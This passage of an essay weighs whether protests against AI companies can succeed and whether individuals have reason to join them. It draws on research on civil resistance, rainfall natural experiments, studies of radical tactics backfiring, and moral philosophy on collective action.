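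Dworschak also tested the comparison between peaceful and violent campaigns. Adding a single failed peaceful campaign to the 134 campaigns in one of the book's main statistical models was usually enough to make the advantage of nonviolence statistically insignificant. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) report that the book misstated some results and that others change under reasonable alternative methods. Chenoweth and Stephan issued an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026. These criticisms weaken the claim that peaceful campaigns do better than armed ones. They have little bearing on how often peaceful campaigns succeed, which matters more to someone deciding whether to join a march.

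By Chenoweth's count, fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns have succeeded since 2010, down from a peak of 65 per cent in the 1990s. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab says that mass movements demanding democracy have lost about 90 per cent of the time since 2010. The two figures cover different sets of movements, and the second may include more recent defeats.

Chenoweth attributes most of the decline to changes in the movements. Average peak participation fell from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent after 2010. Organisers now rely heavily on marches, which they can arrange quickly through social media, and neglect strikes, which are more disruptive. More than half of the recent movements also had a violent fringe, compared with about a third before. If this explanation is right, the protests against AI companies share a weakness of the less successful campaigns,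 because they rely on marches. The proposed walkout by researchers would be closer to the strikes used in more successful ones.

### The 3.5 per cent figure

Chenoweth also observed that no government in the original data had withstood a challenge that drew 3.5 per cent of its population to a single peak event. Many campaigners treat this figure as a target, which in the United States would mean nearly 12 million people. Harvard Kennedy School's *3.5% rule* reports that between 2 million and 4.8 million people joined the "No Kings" protests against President Trump on 14 June 2025, which is 0.6 to 1.4 per cent of the population. The 100,000 people sought for the march on Washington would be 0.03 per cent.

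That comparison shouldn't discourage anyone much. Chenoweth's *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2024) reports that most successful movements never reached 3.5 per cent of the population, and that one in Bahrain failed after passing 6 per cent. The figure describes past movements, and reaching it doesn't guarantee that a future one will succeed. When that many people protest, many more usually sympathise, so the crowd is partly a sign of support that would have put pressure on the government anyway. An organiser who drew the same crowd by booking a famous band would not have that support. Politics Outdoors' *The 3.5% fallacy* (2025) raises the related question of when so large a share of a population could protest peacefully at all.

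### Protests against technologies

AI protesters' goal is closer to halting a technology than to removing a president. A historical review on the Effective Altruism Forum examined several cases in which people restrained a technology and estimated how much protest had raised the probability of each outcome.

In one case, Harvard researchers planned a balloon flight over northern Sweden to prepare for an experiment in cooling the planet with reflective particles. The Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups objected in an open letter, and about a month later the project's advisory committee put the flight on hold. The review estimates that protest raised the chance of cancellation by 30 to 60 percentage points. Its estimates are 30 to 50 points for Europe's halt to new approvals of genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, and 10 to 30 for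 Germany's exit from nuclear power, which energy companies had strong financial reasons to resist.

The reviewer had taken part in AI protests and spent only a few hours on each case, so these ranges are rough judgements. The reviewer also looked for cases where restraint had happened, so the review can't be used to estimate how often protests against technologies fail. It does show that campaigners have sometimes beaten a profitable industry, and in the case of the crops they did so without a disaster to cite.

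But a victory like the one in Europe would not stop the AI race. Europe grows about 0.1 million hectares of genetically modified crops a year, while the United States grows more than 70 million. European shoppers who disliked the crops could be content with that result, because American farmers' crops did not end up in European fields. People who fear that superintelligence would kill everyone gain much less from keeping it out of one continent. The Swedish flight was also an unusually easy target, since a university was running it and had invested far less in it than AI companies have in their models.

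### Rain, votes and birth defects

Case histories don't show what would have happened without the protest. Michael Dickens's *Do protests work?* (2025) therefore reviews only natural experiments, in which something close to chance determines where people protest. Most of them rely on unexpected rain, which keeps protesters at home and has no obvious connection with how a county votes years later. Researchers can therefore compare places where it rained on the day of the protest with places that stayed dry.

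One such study examined the rallies of the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, on 15 April 2009. Republicans' later share of the vote was about one percentage point lower where it had rained, and each extra protester was associated with about 12.6 extra Republican votes. As a check, the researchers repeated the calculation with rain on 627 other dates, and almost none showed as large an effect. Another study found that counties with rain on the first Earth Day in 1970 had more birth defects a decade later, presumably because smaller demonstrations led to weaker support for controlling pollution. A study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests failed the same kind of check because rain about a month before the protests predicted the vote nearly as well as rain during them. Dickens therefore left it out of his combined estimates.

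Dickens is about 90 per cent confident that protests work in certain contexts, but unsure how far the result generalises. He discloses that he donated to PauseAI US and would prefer to find that protests work, but his standard of evidence is stricter than most. Climate Emergency Fund's *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* (2026), for instance, cites a finding that American states with more climate protests had lower emissions, even after allowing for residents' ideology. States with a more determined environmental movement might have had both more protests and lower emissions, even if the protests didn't reduce emissions.

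These natural experiments concern large, mostly lawful protests in the United States and their effects on votes and attitudes. Nobody has measured the effect of a crowd of 150. Tea Party supporters could also vote for a sympathetic party at the next election, while opponents of the AI race have only a few politicians on their side.

People are mostly right to doubt that protest will halt the AI race, but probably wrong if they think it changes nothing. According to TriplePundit, researchers at Social Change Lab, which studies protest, similarly concluded that most movements fail but a small share change opinion, policy or behaviour.

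### Do radical tactics backfire?

In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments in which people learned about a movement that used either moderate tactics or extreme ones, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. People supported the movement less when its tactics were extreme, whether it campaigned for animal rights, against abortion or against Trump. Feinberg and colleagues attribute the effect to moral disapproval. Observers who thought the tactics immoral felt less connected to the protesters and identified with them less.

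Activists may not expect extreme tactics to reduce public support. In an earlier version of the research, *Extreme protest tactics reduce popular support for social movements*, self-described activists were willing to use extreme tactics because they thought these would win public support. They would fit the claim that people act when they expect success, although their expectation was wrong. Others may not be trying to persuade anyone. In PsyPost's *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (2020), the researchers suggest that people who believe change is largely impossible may take extreme action to express themselves.

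James Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objects that everyone in the experiments hears about the protest, whereas outside the laboratory radical protests get far more coverage than moderate ones. This is a good objection if a radical protest still wins over some of the people who hear of it. Suppose a march reaches a million people and persuades one in 100, while a blockade reaches ten million and persuades one in 200. The march gains 10,000 supporters and the blockade 50,000. But if the blockade instead puts off one in 200, the cause loses 50,000 supporters, and more coverage would increase the loss.

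A radical group can also help a moderate one while remaining unpopular itself. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) found that people supported a moderate group more after reading about a radical group in the same movement. The radical group's tactics produced this effect, probably by making the moderates look reasonable in comparison. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in Britain by surveying the same people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a much milder organisation. However, some people may simply have been paying more attention to climate news, which could have affected both their awareness and their support.

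The two sets of findings are compatible, because one concerns support for the group that breaks the rules and the other concerns support for other groups in the same movement. A blockade by Stop AI could therefore reduce support for Stop AI and increase support for PauseAI, if the public can tell the two apart. Telling them apart is harder when a man accused of throwing a petrol bomb has posted in PauseAI's chat forum.

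Dickens cites a study, also based on rainfall, in which violent protests in the 1960s cost the civil rights cause votes, and Chenoweth finds that campaigns with a violent fringe tend to be less successful. Fear of backfire is therefore a strong reason to avoid violent protest, but only a weak reason to avoid a lawful march. A sit-in falls between them. Unlike a hunger strike, which obstructs nobody, a sit-in in Anthropic's lobby inconveniences the company's staff and visitors, but it doesn't hold up thousands of drivers, so the experiments on blocked highways probably overstate how much the public would resent it.

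### What carries over to AI companies

Chenoweth argues that governments fall when soldiers, officials and business owners stop cooperating with them, and that large and varied crowds make such defections more likely. An AI company also depends on cooperation, mainly from its researchers, investors, customers and the governments that regulate it. By this reasoning, a crowd at the company's door could matter if it led some of them to withdraw their support, even though it cannot itself stop a model from training. Reichstadter's hope of finding ten people of integrity inside Anthropic was a small version of the same idea.

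The success rates for national campaigns transfer less well to the AI race. A national movement can win by toppling its own president, but a movement to halt the race would have to stop more than one company. Chenoweth also notes that successful uprisings often follow years of preparation, and people who expect superintelligence by the end of the decade may not have that long. These differences suggest that the chance of halting the race by protest is well below the recent 34 per cent success rate of national campaigns, though nobody has the data to say how far below.

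### One marcher among 100,000

The forecast may be right that the chance is small, but the philosopher Shelly Kagan argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that even a tiny chance of being decisive can be reason enough to act. He imagines a butcher who orders 25 more chickens each time he has sold 25. A shopper who buys one chicken probably won't trigger an order. But she has a 1 in 25 chance of completing a batch, which would cause the deaths of 25 chickens, so on average her purchase causes one chicken's death.

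The same reasoning applies to a march that needs 100,000 people to succeed. A woman thinks that turnout without her is equally likely to be any number from 50,000 to 150,000. She changes the outcome only if exactly 99,999 others come, and the chance of that is about 1 in 100,000. If the trip costs her $500, going is worthwhile if success is worth more than 100,000 times that in total, which is $50 million, or about 15 cents for each person in the United States. If a full march had a 1 in 100 chance of bringing about a treaty, the treaty would have to be worth more than about $15 per person.

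This is the decision rule from the beginning, except that B, the value of success, now includes what everyone gains. So someone who cares about other people at all can have a good reason to protest even though she will almost certainly make no difference.

The argument depends on the turnout she expects. If she is confident that about 5,000 people will come, her chance of being decisive is practically nil, and no value placed on success would justify going. But if she allows a 1 in 1,000 chance that her forecast is badly wrong and turnout could be anything from 50,000 to 150,000, her chance of being decisive is 1 in 100 million, and success would have to be worth about $150 to each American to justify going. A person who believes that the AI race could kill everyone would gladly pay that much to prevent it.

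But the 1 in 1,000 figure is made up, and 1 in a million would be as easy to defend. High stakes also strengthen the case for anything else that makes stopping the race slightly more likely, such as telephoning a senator or helping to draft a bill, as much as they do for the march. They are a reason to do something, but the choice between actions depends on which is likely to achieve most.

### Slack in the system

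Mark Budolfson (2019) objects that Kagan's butcher is unrealistic. In real supply chains, shops over-order, food spoils and managers round their figures, so one shopper's decision can leave every order unchanged. A shopper who knows this may have good reason to think she is nowhere near a threshold, in which case her expected effect is much smaller than the average effect per shopper.

AI companies have slack too. If a company has 20 replacements waiting, a researcher who expects to be the third to resign knows that the company can absorb her resignation. A company that can keep operating with 35 protesters at its entrance can presumably keep operating with 36.

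Marches have a different kind of slack because nobody counts the marchers exactly, as the widely varying estimates for Leipzig show. A politician who hears that "about 100,000" people marched would have heard the same if one of them had stayed home. Kagan could reply that inexact counting hides the threshold but doesn't remove it, since some person's arrival still tips an observer's estimate from 90,000 to 100,000, and nobody knows in advance who that will be. I find no flaw in this reply when the marcher has no idea how close the threshold is, but it fails when she has good evidence that she is far from it, as the third researcher does.

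The Tea Party study offers some support for Kagan. Across hundreds of counties, those with bigger crowds tended to get more votes, which would be surprising if only one huge threshold mattered. But an average over so many counties cannot show what difference the last person to arrive made.

### Helping without being decisive

Kagan and Budolfson both assume that a person has helped only if things would have gone worse without her. Julia Nefsky (2017) questions this assumption. In an example from Derek Parfit, thousands of people each pour a pint of water into a cart for thousands of thirsty men in a desert to share. No single pint makes a noticeable difference to any of the men, yet it seems odd to tell someone who poured in a pint that she did not help.

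Nefsky argues that an act can help bring about a result if, at the time of the act, the result might still fail to happen partly because too few people act that way. The act is then not superfluous, even if it turns out that the others would have managed without it. This view supports joining a march whose turnout is in doubt. It doesn't support joining when 200,000 people are certain to come and 100,000 are enough, because there is no longer a risk of failing for lack of marchers. It also gives little support to joining a march that has no prospect of success, since nobody can help bring about a result that will not happen.

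It is hard to say how much weight such a reason carries. If the woman's actions won't affect whether the treaty is signed, a critic can ask why she should spend $500 to be among the people who helped. Nefsky explains why she has a reason to go, but not how to weigh it against the rent. Kagan's calculation does give it a weight, but requires probabilities that few protesters could estimate.

### Reasons that do not depend on success

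Other reasons to act would remain even if failure were certain. They make up much of the decision rule's S, the value of acting whatever happens.

One reason to act even when success is unlikely is to avoid complicity. Christopher Kutz (2000) argues that people who knowingly take part in a joint project share responsibility for what it does, even if their own contribution changes nothing. An engineer at an AI company who thinks the race is reckless therefore has a reason to stop working on it, even if the company would replace her. This reason is much weaker for a teacher who has never worked in AI, and it is a reason to stop contributing, perhaps by cancelling a subscription, rather than to join a sit-in.

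Another reason to protest when success is unlikely is self-respect. Bernard Boxill (1976), writing about Black Americans under racial oppression, argued that people who have been wronged may protest without any hope of relief, because protesting assures them that they know their own worth. Someone who believes a few companies are gambling with her life could make the same argument. Her case is less clear than Boxill's, because the companies' leaders deny wronging her and may be sincere.

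Thomas Hill (1979) defended protest as a way of dissociating oneself from an evil that one can't prevent. Religious pacifists have long called something similar "bearing witness". In a review of Chenoweth and Stephan's book *Why Civil Resistance Works*, the blogger jeltzz explains that his or her Christian nonviolence does not depend on its effectiveness, so the statistical criticisms presumably would not undermine it. Reichstadter gave a reason of this kind for his fast.

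These reasons are real, but they seldom require a particular tactic. A person can bear witness in a letter to a newspaper, for example. These reasons can also mislead people. Bernard Williams (1981) discussed the charge of moral self-indulgence, which applies to someone who cares more about her own integrity than about the people her action is meant to help. A protester who expected her blockade to damage the cause but went ahead to keep her conscience clear would deserve that charge.

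### A reasonable chance of success

In just war theory, hopelessness is a reason not to act, because going to war requires a reasonable chance of success. The Catholic Church's catechism, for example, requires "serious prospects of success". The rationale is that war kills people, and killing them for nothing is wrong even in a just cause.

Daniel Statman (2008) points to the Jewish fighters of the Warsaw Ghetto in 1943 as a hard case. They knew that they could not save themselves, yet hardly anyone blames them for fighting. Statman suggests that they were defending their honour and could succeed in that. A success condition has to allow for aims of this kind, or it would wrongly imply that the fighters were unjustified.

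Requiring a chance of success makes most sense as a way to limit harm to people who have not agreed to bear it. The more an action hurts others, the more likely it must be to succeed. A lawful march delays bystanders by a few minutes, so it needs hardly any chance of success. Blocking a motorway needs a better chance, because it may hold up an ambulance. A hunger striker mainly harms himself, though his family may suffer too. The necessity defence in American law is much stricter, but a court's reasons for limiting excuses do not settle what a person may do in good conscience.

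John Rawls (1971) argued that people may have a right to civil disobedience and still act unwisely if they only provoke retaliation, so they should plan their action to advance its aims. So even a protester who harms nobody else has a duty not to damage the cause and a duty not to waste effort that it needs. The duty not to waste effort is easy to exaggerate, because most people who skip a march do not spend the afternoon on something more useful, and a volunteer who marches on Saturday can usually still write to her senator on Sunday.

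### Which doubts are good excuses

"One more person won't matter" is the weakest excuse, at least while the outcome is undecided. It is true of nearly everyone in nearly every successful movement, and Kagan's calculation shows why it doesn't by itself justify staying at home when the stakes are high and taking part takes only a day. It is a better excuse for someone with evidence that their action would be absorbed without changing the outcome, such as the researcher who would resign alone.

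A well-founded belief that too few people will come can excuse a person from an expensive journey to a march that needs 100,000, but not from easy steps that would raise turnout or show how many others would come. Signing the conditional pledge is one such step, so pessimism about turnout is a poor reason to refuse. The belief also doesn't excuse her from a march that can do some good with 300 people, unless she has reason to think that small marches do harm.

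Someone who doubts that a tactic would work even with a full turnout is excused from that tactic, but she still has whatever reason she had to act. If she believes that the race endangers everyone and that sit-ins are useless, she should look for a better tactic. She can always find another option to compare, so at some point she should choose one and act, even if it may not be the best. Giving one evening a month to a campaign she thinks has a modest chance does more than continuing to look for one that is sure to win.

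The fear that a protest will backfire is the strongest of the doubts, because it would be a reason not to act even if acting took no effort and carried no risk. It also needs the most evidence, and there is far better evidence on violence and severe disruption than on marches. Anyone who raises this doubt should be able to say whom the action would put off and why those people's support matters.

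The sacrifice involved can also excuse people from protesting, which is a different reason from doubting that protest will succeed. Few moral views require a worker on a visa to risk deportation, or a parent to go to jail, for a small chance of slowing an AI company. Someone in that position can say that the sacrifice is too great, without claiming that protest is futile, and do something less demanding instead.
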